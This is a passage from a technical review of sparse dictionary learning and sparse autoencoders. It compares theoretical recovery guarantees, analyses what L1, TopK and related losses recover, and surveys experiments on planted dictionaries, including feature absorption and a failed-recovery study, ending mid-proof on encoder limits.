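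Barak, Kelner and Steurer (2014), in *Dictionary Learning and Tensor Decomposition via the Sum-of-Squares Method*, use a larger even exponent r in place of 4. If Σ sᵢ² is at most σ, then Σ sᵢʳ is at most σ times the largest |sᵢ|^(r−2). So for large r, Σ sᵢʳ is close to one only if u nearly coincides with a feature. Finding such a u means maximising a polynomial with many misleading local maxima. The paper uses the sum-of-squares method to replace this problem with a series of convex ones.

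Their algorithm handles superposition if N is at most a constant multiple of d. It runs in polynomial time when K is at most N^(1−δ) for some fixed δ > 0. If a small constant fraction of the features is active, it takes time N^O(log N), and *Polynomial-time Tensor Decompositions with Sum-of-Squares* (2016) reduced this to polynomial time. These algorithms are far too slow to use in practice, and they recover each feature only to a chosen accuracy.

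Moment methods also need many samples. The fourth moments of y are in effect the covariance of the roughly d²/2 pairwise products of its entries. Estimating a covariance matrix accurately in all directions usually takes at least as many samples as there are variables, so one would expect to need about d² samples, and more for higher moments.

Like the clustering method, this analysis assumes that positive and negative codes balance, which is not true of SAE codes. Barak and colleagues point out that subtracting one sample from another fixes this. The difference has symmetric codes, but up to twice as many active features and more noise.

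### The guarantees compared

The table omits constants and, for Arora and Agarwal, logarithms in the sample counts. Most of the figures come from Błasiok and Nelson's comparison. The last row gives the older physics prediction for contrast.

| Result | More features than dimensions? | Active features per sample | Samples | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hillar and Sommer | Yes | Up to d/2 | Combinatorial in K | Unique, but no algorithm |
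| Spielman and colleagues, uniqueness | No | Constant fraction of N | N log N | Unique, but no algorithm |
| ER-SpUD with all pairs | No | √N | N log N | Exact, without noise |
| Sun and colleagues | No | Up to N/3 | Polynomial | Exact, without noise |
| Arora and colleagues | Yes, nearly perpendicular features | Smaller of N^(2/5) and √d/log d | N²/K² + NK² | Any accuracy, tolerates noise |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Yes, nearly perpendicular features | d^(1/4) | N² | Recovery without noise |
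| Barak and colleagues | Yes, up to a constant multiple | N^(1−δ) | Polynomial | Approximate, tolerates noise |
| AMP, replica prediction | Yes | Constant fraction of N | Proportional to N | Small average error, no proof |

Other theorems bound the number of samples needed for a learned dictionary to represent new data about as well as it represents the training data. *Multi-Dictionary Learning for Low Rank Sparse Coding* (2025) proves one such bound. Bounds of this type do not imply that the true dictionary is unique or that an efficient algorithm can find it, as Spielman and colleagues note about earlier ones. Some guarantees apply to SAEs themselves, such as those in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025).

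### Hardness when samples grow in proportion to features

The physics predictions assume that N exceeds d, a fixed fraction of the features is active, and P is proportional to N. None of the proofs for efficient algorithms covers this setting. The clustering theorem requires ρ to shrink as N grows. The sum-of-squares theorems allow a small fixed ρ, but the number of samples can grow as a high power of N. These results are therefore compatible with a hard region that ends at a few samples per feature. The requirement of N^(3/2) samples also does not contradict the prediction that AMP needs only a constant multiple of N, because that requirement comes from the proof for one particular algorithm.

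For square dictionaries with very sparse codes, the replica predictions and the proven results nearly agree on how many samples are needed. The replica equations predict that both π* and π_F approach one sample per feature as ρ goes to zero, so recovery becomes easy at almost the same number of samples at which it becomes possible. ER-SpUD provably succeeds with N log N samples, and when K is constant, every algorithm needs at least that many, up to a constant factor.

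The large sample counts in superposition could reflect a real barrier or only the limits of current methods. The history of the problem is a reason for caution, because earlier lower bounds were correct but each applied only to a particular algorithm. Researchers regarded √N active features as a natural limit until the sphere and sum-of-squares methods exceeded it. ER-SpUD no longer needed N^1.99 samples once it reused its samples in more pairs.

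A bound on all low-degree polynomials, like those for a single hidden vector, would be broader evidence. *Computational lower bounds in latent models* (2025) derives such bounds for clustering, the special case of dictionary learning in which each sample contains one feature at a fixed strength. The results do not directly apply to samples that mix many features. Low-degree bounds can also mislead, as *Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery* (2026) shows for another problem of finding hidden directions. Noiseless dictionary learning may need similar care, because low-degree polynomials tolerate random noise, whereas algorithms such as ER-SpUD rely on the equations holding exactly.

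The theorems therefore make it plausible that there is a hard region in superposition when P is proportional to N, but they are weak evidence for it. They are stronger evidence that any such region need not persist with unlimited data, at least when the active fraction is small enough and there are not too many features relative to the number of dimensions.

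## What a penalised reconstruction loss recovers at its minimum

A Bayes-optimal student averages over every dictionary and set of codes that could explain the data, whereas SAE training searches for the single dictionary with the lowest reconstruction error plus sparsity penalty. Even a perfect optimiser will therefore return a wrong dictionary if it has a lower loss than the true one. To see when this happens, suppose that training always reaches the minimum and, except where noted, that every sample gets its best possible codes.

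### A limit on the number of active codes

Sakata and Kabashima (2012) analysed a least-squares student that minimises ‖Y − FX‖² while keeping a fixed fraction of the entries of X non-zero. If the data are noiseless and this fraction equals the true value ρ, the true dictionary becomes a stable solution at α/(α − ρ) samples per feature, which is the counting bound π*. A fraction larger than ρ requires more samples. At α = 0.5 and ρ = 0.1, allowing 12% non-zero entries instead of 10% raises the requirement from 1.25 samples per feature to about 1.9.

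However, solutions unrelated to the truth may fit the data equally well. In the replica calculation, they stop doing so only when

P/N > α / (√α − √ρ_eff)², with ρ_eff = ρ + 2vφ(v) < α.

Here φ is the standard Gaussian density, and v is the value that the absolute value of a standard Gaussian variable exceeds with probability ρ. The term 2vφ(v) represents the extra freedom from choosing which codes are active. At ρ = 0.1 it is 0.34, so a student with 10% of its codes active can fit data as flexibly as if 44% of them were free. The next table compares the resulting thresholds, in samples per feature, with the older predictions for the Bayes-optimal student and AMP at α = 0.5.

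| ρ | Bayes-optimal | AMP | Limited number of codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.11 | 2.00 | 16 |
| 0.10 | 1.25 | 2.04 | 255 |
| 0.20 | 1.67 | 3.84 | no finite number |

The errors below the threshold also differ. A Bayes-optimal student that has learned nothing estimates every dictionary entry as zero, which gives an error of 1 on the scale used earlier. The least-squares student must return a full-length dictionary, which has an error of 2 if it is unrelated to the true one.

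The last column probably exaggerates the disadvantage of using a penalty, since Sakata and Kabashima suspected that their unstable solution gives only an upper bound. Counting equations also supports this. Above π*, a wrong pattern of active codes leaves more equations than unknowns, so it generally cannot fit noiseless data exactly. The true threshold for this student could therefore be much closer to π*.

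### When the true dictionary is a local minimum for L1

An SAE with an L1 penalty penalises the total size of the code entries instead of the number that are nonzero. In *Dictionary Identification*, Gribonval and Schnass (2009) studied the noiseless version, which minimises Σ|xᵢ| over all codes and dictionaries with unit-length atoms that reproduce the data exactly. They asked when the true dictionary is a local minimum, meaning that no small change to it reduces the total.

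Two features in two dimensions show what decides this. Let μ > 0 be the inner product of their directions, and tilt f₂ away from f₁ by a small amount t, so that f₂′ is proportional to f₂ − tf₁. To first order,

x₁f₁ + x₂f₂ = (x₁ + tx₂) f₁ + (1 − tμ) x₂ f₂′.

The second code shrinks by tμ|x₂|. In exchange, the first code changes by tx₂. If feature 1 is inactive, which happens in a fraction 1 − ρ of samples, this adds t|x₂| to the total. If it is active and the signs are random, the change averages out. The tilt therefore pays only if μ > 1 − ρ, and the true dictionary is a local minimum if

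μ < 1 − ρ.

Gribonval and Schnass ran two-dimensional simulations with sparse codes and arrived at the same inequality, as a rule of thumb. For square dictionaries of any size, they proved that the true dictionary is a local minimum with high probability if its directions are sufficiently dissimilar and the number of samples exceeds a constant times N log N.

*On the Local Correctness of L^1 Minimization for Dictionary Learning* (2011) extended the theory to dictionaries with more features than dimensions. *Sparse and spurious* (Gribonval, Jenatton and Bach, 2014) also allowed for noise and outliers, and proved that a local minimum exists near the true dictionary with high probability. An earlier analysis of the noisy case, *Local stability and robustness of sparse dictionary learning* (2012), requires the largest inner product between two features to be below a constant divided by K, the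 number of active features. For 20,000 random directions in 10,000 dimensions, the largest inner product is about 0.06, which limits K to about 16 times that constant.

These guarantees cover only one neighbourhood, so they don't rule out a better minimum elsewhere. They also assume planted models whose features don't depend on one another.

### How the penalty and noise move the minimum

When the data are noisy, the usual loss is the LASSO loss, ½‖y − Fx‖² + λΣ|xᵢ|, minimised over both the codes x and the dictionary F. The penalty shrinks the codes and also tilts the learned dictionary directions away from the true ones.

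Take two perpendicular features with non-negative codes, each of strength one when active, and leave out the SAE's offsets. Tilting f₂ towards f₁ by a small angle t saves about λt on every sample where both are active, because f₂ now supplies part of f₁'s contribution. On samples where only feature 2 is active, the tilt adds an error of about t²/2. The two effects balance at

t ≈ λ × (samples with both active) / (samples with only feature 2 active).

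For independent features, the tilt is λρ/(1 − ρ) radians, or 1.4 degrees at λ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.2. If feature 2 fires in half of the samples where feature 1 fires, the tilt is about 6 degrees, and more samples do not reduce it in either case.

The direct effect of noise shrinks with more samples. If the codes were known, estimating a direction by least squares would give a squared error of about dΔ/n, where n is the number of samples in which that feature is active at strength one. But noise also has an indirect effect. The penalty λ must be large enough to keep noise from activating codes, so noisier data need a larger λ, which tilts the directions further.

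### A feature that fires only with another

The formula for the tilt fails when feature 2 never fires alone. For example, a "labrador" feature (the child, f₂) might fire only when a "dog" feature (the parent, f₁) does. If both have strength one, the activation is either f₁ or f₁ + f₂. The table compares the true dictionary with one that replaces f₂ by the joint direction (f₁ + f₂)/√2, for perpendicular f₁ and f₂ and λ = 0.1.

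| Dictionary | Parent alone: codes and loss | Both active: codes and loss |
|---|---|---|
| Parent, child | 0.9, 0; loss 0.095 | 0.9, 0.9; loss 0.190 |
| Parent, joint direction | 0.9, 0; loss 0.095 | 0, 1.31; loss 0.136 |

Shrinkage reduces every active code by 0.1. When both features are active, the true dictionary needs two codes, which sum to 1.8, while the joint direction needs a single code of 1.31.

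No dictionary of any size has a lower loss than the second dictionary. Since the columns have length one, the codes must add up to at least the length of the reconstruction, with equality only if all the active columns point the same way. The lowest possible loss for an activation of length s is therefore λs − λ²/2 when s is above λ. A dictionary with one column along each of the two activations reaches this limit on every sample.

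The SAE's parent column is then inactive whenever the child is present, which researchers call feature absorption. The SAE's features appear to be "dog, but not labrador" and "labrador", and it has no separate child direction.

Lionel Levine's Math for AI Safety agenda, a collection of open problems for mathematicians, includes a theorem on the best dictionary for a population with two nested features. According to *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026), this dictionary has one column along the parent and one along the normalised joint direction. The theorem assumes optimal codes for every sample, so it does not directly describe trained SAEs, which Plascencia found behave differently.

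The general case is open. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, asks what levels of sparsity, sample size, similarity between directions and correlation between features make every minimum recover the true directions, and what levels make it merge features that occur together.

The true dictionary can have a higher average loss than the merged one even if nesting isn't strict. With the numbers above, it does as long as the child fires alone in no more than about a fifth of its appearances. The strengths don't have to be constant either. If they vary independently between 1 and 2, the child's code is at most twice the parent's. The child's column can then tilt at least as far as f₂ + ½f₁ while still reconstructing every sample exactly, and the total of the codes falls.

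When the strengths are constant, the same activations could come from a parent and a child or from two features that never occur together. Only prior knowledge could distinguish these cases, so the penalty is not the only problem. When the strengths vary independently, their distribution contains information about the child's true direction, but the L1 loss favours a different direction.

### What every L1 minimum must satisfy

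In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) derived conditions that hold at any minimum of the L1 loss with non-negative codes, however the data were generated. The conditions imply that if one learned feature fires only when another is active, the two must have the same direction. Features that fire independently easily satisfy them, and two strongly correlated features can too if each sometimes fires alone.

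The problem persists even if the dictionary leaves out the child feature. If the SAE has a column for the parent, "dog", but none for the child, "labrador", the "dog" column tilts towards the labrador direction, because labradors contribute to the error only when "dog" is active.

Dorrell tested the condition for pairs on an SAE trained on GPT-2 small, an early language model, and found no violations among 3,700 features. The loss would remove nested features even if the network had them, so their absence from an SAE is not evidence that the network lacks them.

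Making the SAE wider creates another problem, even when the features are independent. Adding the joint direction as a third column to a dictionary that already contains f₁ and f₂ lowers the loss whenever both features fire. *Learning Multilevel Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* gives the example of a single "red triangle" feature that replaces "red" and "triangle". Dorrell shows that, with enough columns, one minimum gives every sample its own column, and that adding a column can lower the loss as long as some sample's reconstruction error has length greater than λ.

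The theorem by Peng and colleagues predicts instead that features found by small SAEs persist in larger ones. The two results are compatible because that theorem restricts the size and sparsity of the dictionary, while Dorrell's limit allows any number of columns. If features combine in many proportions, an SAE would need an enormous dictionary to give each combination its own column.

### Reconstruction without a penalty

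*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* analyses an SAE with tied weights and no L1 term. Given an activation y = Fx, where the columns of F are the true feature directions and x contains the feature values, the SAE computes codes c = ReLU(Wy) and reconstructs y as Wᵀc. If the true directions form opposite pairs or regular polygons, as in the toy models of superposition, the paper's closed-form solution is W = Fᵀ. The SAE then recovers the directions exactly, but its codes are ReLU(FᵀFx), which include interference between features.

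Two of the paper's examples show the effect.

- **Shrinking.** One feature has its own dimension, and two others point in opposite directions along a second dimension. True codes of (0.5, 1.0, 0.8) come out as (0.5, 0.2, 0), so the strongest feature no longer appears to be the strongest.
- **Vanishing.** Three features lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another. True codes of (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) come out as (0.3, 0, 0).

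This shrinkage has a different cause from L1 shrinkage. In the first example, the opposite features cancel, leaving only their difference in the activation, so no decoder could recover both codes. In the second, the three directions add up to zero, so (0.4, 0.2, 0) produces the same activation as the true codes. An L1 decoder would find those sparser codes, while a single pass through the encoder gives only (0.3, 0, 0).

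The paper proves that the codes are exact in the limit where each feature is almost never active, provided that no two features have a positive inner product. In that limit, nearly every non-zero activation contains only one feature, and no other feature's code responds to it. But at most 2d features in d dimensions can satisfy the inner-product condition.

The paper's claims about the minimum need further conditions. Any SAE of this type with at least 2d codes can reconstruct every activation perfectly by using d perpendicular directions and their opposites, whatever the true features are. In the 120-degree example, the closed-form solution reconstructs only half of f₁ + f₂, so it is not a minimum for an SAE with four or more codes. The theorem that the solution is unique in the sparse limit fails for two opposite pairs of features in a plane, because rotating all four SAE directions together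 by any angle keeps the reconstruction perfect. Without a sparsity penalty, the loss has the same rotation ambiguity as Gaussian codes.

As a partial remedy, the paper proposes a reweighted loss that gives less weight to errors in dimensions where many features interfere. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, this raised the average interpretability score across 12 layers from 76.1% to 79.8%. The score measures how well a language model can predict which samples activate a feature from a written description of it. Merged features can also be easy to describe, so the higher score does not show that fewer features are merged.

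### TopK, gated and JumpReLU SAEs

Newer SAEs mostly change how the sparsity penalty works. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) proposed TopK SAEs, partly because having to balance reconstruction against sparsity made it hard to study how SAEs scale. Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced gated and JumpReLU SAEs in 2024.

| SAE | How it limits activity | Does the penalty shrink active codes? |
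|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | Charges for the total size of the codes | Yes |
| Gated | Decides separately whether a code is active and how large it is, and applies L1 only to the first decision | Largely avoids it |
| JumpReLU | Sets codes below a learned threshold to zero and charges for the number that remain | No |
| TopK | Keeps the K largest codes in each sample | No |

TopK comes closest to Sakata and Kabashima's student, although their sparsity limit applies to all samples together, as in BatchTopK. A fixed K cannot match the true number of active features in every sample, which varies from about 34 to 46 in most samples of the small example. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) also notes that TopK SAEs tend to develop "dead" features that never activate.

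The choice of encoder also adds assumptions. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes an SAE as two nested optimisation problems, in which the encoder fits codes under its own constraint and the outer problem learns the dictionary. The Kempner Institute's summary of that work, *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?*, warns that switching to another type of SAE may reveal new concepts or hide previously visible ones.

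Penalising the number of nonzero codes removes the shrinkage but not the merging. If the parent and child always have the same strengths, a dictionary with the joint direction needs one code to represent them together, while the true dictionary needs two. If their strengths vary independently, both dictionaries need two codes, as does any dictionary that pairs the parent's direction with another direction in the same plane. In this case the penalty doesn't help identify the child's direction.

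*HiPACE* (2026) calculates when such a penalty favours a single parent column over separate columns for its children. Suppose k children are active together, and each consists of the parent direction plus a perpendicular part of length δ. Separate columns cost λk and reconstruct the activation exactly. A single parent column costs λ and leaves an error of δ²k, so it has the lower loss when

λ > δ²k / (k − 1).

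For two children with δ = 0.3, this happens above λ = 0.18. A mixed dictionary, which contains the parent and a column for what distinguishes each child, does no better here. Encoding a distinguishing part adds λ to the loss and omitting it adds δ², so the loss is lowest when either none of them are encoded, which is the same as using the parent alone, or all of them are, which takes k + 1 codes instead of k.

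## Sparse autoencoders tested on known dictionaries

The loss that an SAE minimises can favour the wrong dictionary, but training may not reach the minimum, and an SAE's encoder rarely produces the best possible codes. Experiments with planted dictionaries show what trained SAEs recover. Some SAEs find nearly every feature, while others find almost none but reconstruct the data just as well.

### Scoring a learned dictionary

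Most scores are based on cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS) is the average, over all true features, of each feature's cosine similarity to the closest learned direction.

An MMCS well above zero can arise by chance. With 256 random directions in 64 dimensions, the best match for a feature typically has a similarity of about 0.34. In MMCS, one learned direction can also count as the best match for several features, so many researchers match true and learned directions one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest total similarity.

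The matched fraction is the share of true features that each have their own learned direction with a cosine similarity above some threshold. A similarity of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of 18 degrees, and 0.8 to 37 degrees. Even 0.95 is lenient compared with the noiseless theory, where successful recovery means a similarity of exactly 1.

Code density is the average fraction of an SAE's codes that are non-zero. If the SAE has as many codes as there are features, its density should equal ρ. A much higher density means the SAE builds each sample from far more directions than the generator used. Explained variance, the share of the data's variance that the reconstruction captures, measures neither the directions nor the codes.

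### The 2022 experiments

In 2022, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge at the AI safety company Conjecture tested whether a plain SAE with an L1 penalty recovers planted features. They drew 512 random directions in 256 dimensions as features and made about five active in each sample. Some features were much more common than others, and some tended to be active together. The training set had roughly 15 million samples.

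The SAE found the features, with an MMCS close to 1, for penalties between about 0.03 and 0.3. The researchers had thought it might reconstruct the data well without finding them. With a weaker penalty, it still reconstructed the data accurately but learned the wrong directions, and with a stronger one, too few codes were active.

The SAE also found almost all of the true features when its dictionary had up to eight times as many codes as there were features, although wider dictionaries needed stronger penalties. MMCS overstates how well these wide SAEs perform, because it ignores every learned direction that is not the best match for a true feature. At the eightfold width, a user who did not know the true features would still have to work out which eighth of the directions matched them.

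For cases where the true dictionary is unknown, the Conjecture team looked for signs of good settings that do not depend on it. One sign was dead codes, which never activate. These appeared when the dictionary was too wide or the sparsity penalty too strong. The largest dictionary and penalty that produced no dead codes fell inside the range where recovery was best.

Other researchers soon replicated the results on planted data, but the setting was easy. Only about 1% of the features were active at a time, whereas L1 minimisation with a known dictionary and non-negative codes can handle 28% at this ratio of features to dimensions. There were also about 29,000 samples per feature.

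### More features and uneven firing rates

Recovery becomes much less reliable when there are more features per dimension or when features fire at very different rates. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, planted between 3,072 and 12,288 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 60 active per sample. They trained each SAE for five passes over a million samples. The table gives the average similarity between learned and true features, matched one to one. In the "uneven" columns, a feature's firing rate is inversely proportional to its rank, so the tenth most common feature fires ten times as often as the hundredth.

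| True features | ReLU, equal rates | TopK, equal rates | ReLU, uneven rates | TopK, uneven rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| 6,144 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| 9,216 | 0.78 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| 12,288 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.36 |

Random directions would score about 0.14 in the last row, so the lowest values are barely better than chance. The ReLU SAE does better with crowding when the firing rates are equal, while TopK does better with uneven rates.

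The thresholds for recovery do not predict this collapse. With 12,288 features at equal rates, L1 minimisation with the true dictionary could handle about 156 active features, far more than 60. The data contain 81 samples per feature, and the replica equations predict that AMP starts to learn at 16. The samples were also sufficient in practice, since the method Choi and colleagues propose recovered nearly the whole dictionary in all 16 settings they tried. Their method optimises each sample's codes separately instead of using an encoder.

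Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, packed features more tightly still, with 3,200 in 100 dimensions and 20 active per sample. They tested TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs, giving each the correct number of codes and the correct average number of active ones. (A Matryoshka SAE also trains nested parts of its dictionary to reconstruct the data on their own.) When all the features fired equally often, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while the other three types recovered almost none. BatchTopK learned a direction with a similarity above 0.8 for only three of the 3,200 features.

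TopK succeeds here even though this setting lies beyond the L1 limit. Even with the true dictionary, L1 minimisation with non-negative codes could handle only about 16 active features. That limit is specific to finding codes with L1, and a method that does not use L1 can evidently learn the directions when more features are active.

When Korznikov and colleagues let the firing rates range from about three in a million to 6%, recovery fell to 43% for TopK and to 7–9% for the other three types. Almost all the features that the SAEs found were among the most common. All four types still explained about 71% of the variance, because the common features account for most of it.

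Explained variance can also be misleadingly low for an SAE that has learned the right directions. The ReLU SAE in the first row of the table learned its 3,072 directions almost perfectly but explained only 66% of the variance. The three types that failed on equally common features in the experiment by Korznikov and colleagues explained about 67%.

How sparse the codes must be also depends on what counts as recovery. In the experiments in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, SAEs reproduced every feature's value as well as its direction only when the features were extremely sparse.

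### A benchmark with dependent features

Real features probably depend on each other, but most of these generators leave out that dependence. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a standard planted dataset that includes it, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and about 34 active per sample. Two thirds of the features belong to trees, in which a child can fire only if its parent does and siblings never fire together. The features are also weakly correlated, and some fire more often than others.

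Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared five types of SAE on 200 million samples. They treated each code as a detector for the true feature closest to its direction and calculated its F1 score, which is high only if the code fires on most of the feature's appearances and rarely at other times. The best SAE, a Matryoshka, reached about 0.88. Logistic regression trained on the true labels averaged 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features. The activations therefore contained enough information for a simple linear detector to identify those features.

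Allowing more codes to be active made the SAEs detect more of each feature's appearances but produced more false positives. Making the features vary more in strength improved the learned directions but lowered the F1 scores, because weak activations became harder to distinguish from interference.

Here too, an SAE could reconstruct the data well with the wrong directions. The benchmark includes matching pursuit SAEs, which choose directions one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next. They reconstructed the data best but scored poorly on directions and detection. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs reconstructed the data even more accurately while their directions got worse, because their more flexible way of choosing codes let them make up for the wrong directions.

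The recommended SAE has only 4,096 codes for 16,384 features, so these scores do not measure full recovery. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this width, reasoning that SAEs for language models also have fewer codes than there are true features. But a narrow SAE can lower its loss by mixing features, so some of the errors would occur even with perfect training.

Other researchers have since used the benchmark to test the scores themselves. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) compares 35 trained SAEs with deliberately damaged ones and with an ideal SAE that is given the true directions and codes.

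### An experiment without a single recovery

The most discouraging result comes from Plascencia, who ran an experiment that Levine's agenda specifies in detail as open problem MAIS-O43. The problem is to determine when an SAE switches from recovering features to merging them as more features become nested. The data come from the following generator.

1. Draw 256 random directions in 64 dimensions and pair them up as possible parents and children.
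2. In each sample, switch on each feature with probability 1/32. In a chosen fraction of the pairs, called the nesting fraction, switch the child off again unless its parent is on.
3. Give each active feature a random strength between 1 and 2, and add up the results without noise.

The SAE has a ReLU encoder, an L1 penalty and no offset on its output. Training consists of 200,000 Adam updates, each using the whole training set of 262,144 samples. The full design has 165 combinations of nesting fraction, penalty and width, with 20 random starts for each. Since one combination took at least ten hours on a GPU, Plascencia ran only ten of the combinations, or 200 fits.

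A fit counts as a recovery if every true feature has its own learned direction with a similarity of at least 0.95. It contains a merge if some learned direction is close to a mixture of two features without being close to either one. None of the 200 fits was a recovery or contained a merge. The table shows averages over the 20 starts for seven of the ten combinations.

| Nested pairs | Penalty λ | SAE width | Matched fraction | Median best similarity | Active codes, learned | Active features, true |
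|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 256 | 0% | 0.58 | 123 | 8 |
| Half | 0.0001 | 256 | 0% | 0.47 | 80 | 6 |
| Half | 0.001 | 256 | 0.1% | 0.57 | 78 | 6 |
| Half | 0.003 | 256 | 0.5% | 0.73 | 115 | 6 |
| Half | 0.01 | 256 | 0% | 0.58 | 122 | 6 |
| All | 0.01 | 256 | 0% | 0.47 | 115 | 4 |
| Half | 0.001 | 512 | 3.6% | 0.71 | 120 | 6 |

The learned directions are better than random ones, which would score about 0.34, but very few are close to a true feature. The 200 fits produced only 215 of 51,200 possible matches. Most features would still be unmatched under a looser criterion. In the best combination with 256 codes, about 23 of the 256 features had a learned direction with a similarity of at least 0.9.

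Yet the reconstructions were nearly perfect, with errors of at most about 0.1% of the signal. The SAEs used far too many codes to achieve this. The fraction of codes that were active was 10 to 28 times the true fraction, although this counts even extremely weak activations. The SAE with 512 codes had the lowest ratio, 10, but in absolute numbers it had about 20 times as many active codes as it should have. In every combination, the average number of active codes exceeded the 64 dimensions, which means that many different sets of directions could have reproduced the data.

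Widening the SAE helped more than anything else. Doubling the number of codes from 256 to 512, with half the pairs nested and λ = 0.001, raised the matched fraction from 0.1% to 3.6%. Median similarity also rose, and chance explains little of that rise, because doubling the size of a random dictionary raises the score only from about 0.34 to 0.37. In 5 of the 20 wide fits, the SAE learned at least one feature twice.

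Nesting made little difference, and no merge appeared even when every feature belonged to a nested pair. The theorem that predicts merging assumes optimal codes, so the absence of merging does not prove that training missed the minimum of the SAE's own loss.

### Longer training and a different optimiser

Plascencia tested two simple explanations on the combination with the highest median similarity (half the pairs nested, 256 codes and λ = 0.003).

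The first test continued the 20 fits for another 200,000 updates. The median similarity rose only from 0.727 to 0.729 and the matched fraction stayed at about 0.4%, so stopping too early was not the problem, at least in this combination.

The second test replaced the optimiser. Most researchers train SAEs on small random batches, so Plascencia repeated the fits from the same starting points with batches of 4,096 samples. The median similarity reached 0.739 after about 60,000 updates and then stayed flat. The fits again produced no recoveries or merges.

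Training with small batches was also about 64 times faster, which made it practical to run all 165 combinations. These 3,300 additional fits produced no full recoveries and no merges either. The highest average matched fraction was 4.6%, for SAEs with 512 codes, λ = 0.001 and no nesting. However, 1,100 of the fits used only 128 codes and could not have recovered all 256 features.

Plascencia notes several limits to the results. The 3,300 fits depart from the specified protocol, which covers only ten combinations so far. All the fits use the same planted dictionary and the same plain type of SAE. The effect of nesting is hard to interpret because a nested child is active in only one sample in 1,024, which makes it 32 times rarer than other features. The result shows only that this kind of training did not achieve recovery, which may still be possible.

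The paper calls the outcome a "diffuse phase". It uses "phase" more loosely than physicists do, for whom a phase has boundaries that sharpen as the system grows. All the fits had the same size, 64 dimensions and 256 features, so they cannot show whether such a boundary exists.

### Where the experiment lies on the phase diagram

The thresholds apply most directly to the fits without nesting, where every feature fires independently at the same rate. These fits use noiseless data with α = 64/256 = 0.25 and ρ = 1/32 ≈ 0.031.

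| | Experiment | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Samples per feature, counting bound π* | 1,024 | 1.14 |
| Samples per feature at which a slight hint grows, π_F | 1,024 | 4 |
| Active features, L1 limit for codes of either sign | 8 of 256 | 17 |
| Active features, L1 limit for non-negative codes | 8 of 256 | 23 |

The experiment has about 900 times as many samples as the counting bound requires and 256 times as many as π_F. It is also well within the limits for L1 minimisation with a known dictionary. The number of active features varies across samples but rarely exceeds 17. The L1 limits are gradual with only 64 dimensions, so L1 minimisation would probably still fail on some samples.

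The replica equations assume that active codes are Gaussian with mean zero, but here they lie between 1 and 2. This difference affects π_F, which was already doubtful, but not the counting bound or the L1 limits. The error in π_F would have to be a factor of 256 to matter here.

The position on the phase diagram therefore supports the conclusion that a shortage of samples does not explain the failure. It does not guarantee that AMP or any other efficient algorithm would succeed on these data, since Plascencia tested only SAEs.

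### How the successful experiments differ

In experiments by Choi and colleagues, an SAE of the same general type succeeded at the same ratio of features to dimensions. The table compares that setting with the 2022 experiment and with the protocol fits without nesting.

| | Conjecture | Choi and colleagues | Plascencia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | 256 | 768 | 64 |
| Features per dimension | 2 | 4 | 4 |
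| Samples per feature | about 29,000 | 326 | 1,024 |
| Active features per dimension | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.125 |
| Active codes, learned and true | not comparable | 67 and 60 | 123 and 8 |
| Explained variance | not comparable | 66% | over 99.9% |
| Similarity to true features | close to 1 | 0.98 on average | 0.58 at the median |

The SAE in the middle column succeeded with a third as many samples per feature as the one that failed, which confirms that a lack of samples did not cause the failure. Each of the successful SAE's features did appear more often, about 19,500 times compared with 8,200, but it also had to learn directions in twelve times as many dimensions.

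The experiments differ most in how sparse the learned codes were. Choi and colleagues adjusted the penalty in each setting to keep the number of active codes comparable. Their SAE left a third of the variance unexplained but learned the directions. None of the penalties in the ten protocol combinations produced codes nearly that sparse. Those penalties may have been too weak relative to the reconstruction term, since the Conjecture team also got accurate reconstruction and wrong directions when their penalty was too low. However, in the protocol fits with half the pairs nested, the directions got worse when λ rose from 0.003 to 0.01, so a stronger penalty might not have helped. Comparing the penalty values would not settle this, because the experiments may scale their reconstruction errors differently.

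The features also interfere more in a smaller space. Two random directions typically have an inner product of about 0.125 in 64 dimensions and 0.036 in 768. Plascencia's data also have about 60% more active features per dimension than Choi and colleagues' data. Uneven firing and correlations cannot fully explain failures, because the 2022 data had both and the SAE still succeeded.

These experiments differ in several ways at once, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters most. None of them varies only the number of samples, the variable for which the theory predicts the sharpest changes. It is still unknown whether SAEs have their own sample threshold and, if so, how far it lies above the one predicted for AMP.

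## Whether the encoder, the training or the dictionary limits recovery

A trained SAE can miss the true features because its encoder is too simple to compute the right codes, because training stops at a poor solution, or because the learned directions are wrong. These causes are hard to separate because the encoder and dictionary are trained together, so errors in one can cause errors in the other. Researchers have tried to isolate them by replacing one part at a time in experiments on planted data.

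### What one pass through an encoder can compute

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that no SAE encoder can recover every sparse code exactly when features are in superposition and two or more can be active at once.

The proof needs only a few lines. Let A = W_enc F, so that A_ij is what feature j, at strength one, adds to code i before the ReLU. When feature i is active alone, code i must equal one:

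A_ii + b_i = 1.

When feature j is active as well, code i must still equal one:

A_ii + A_ij + b_i = 1.

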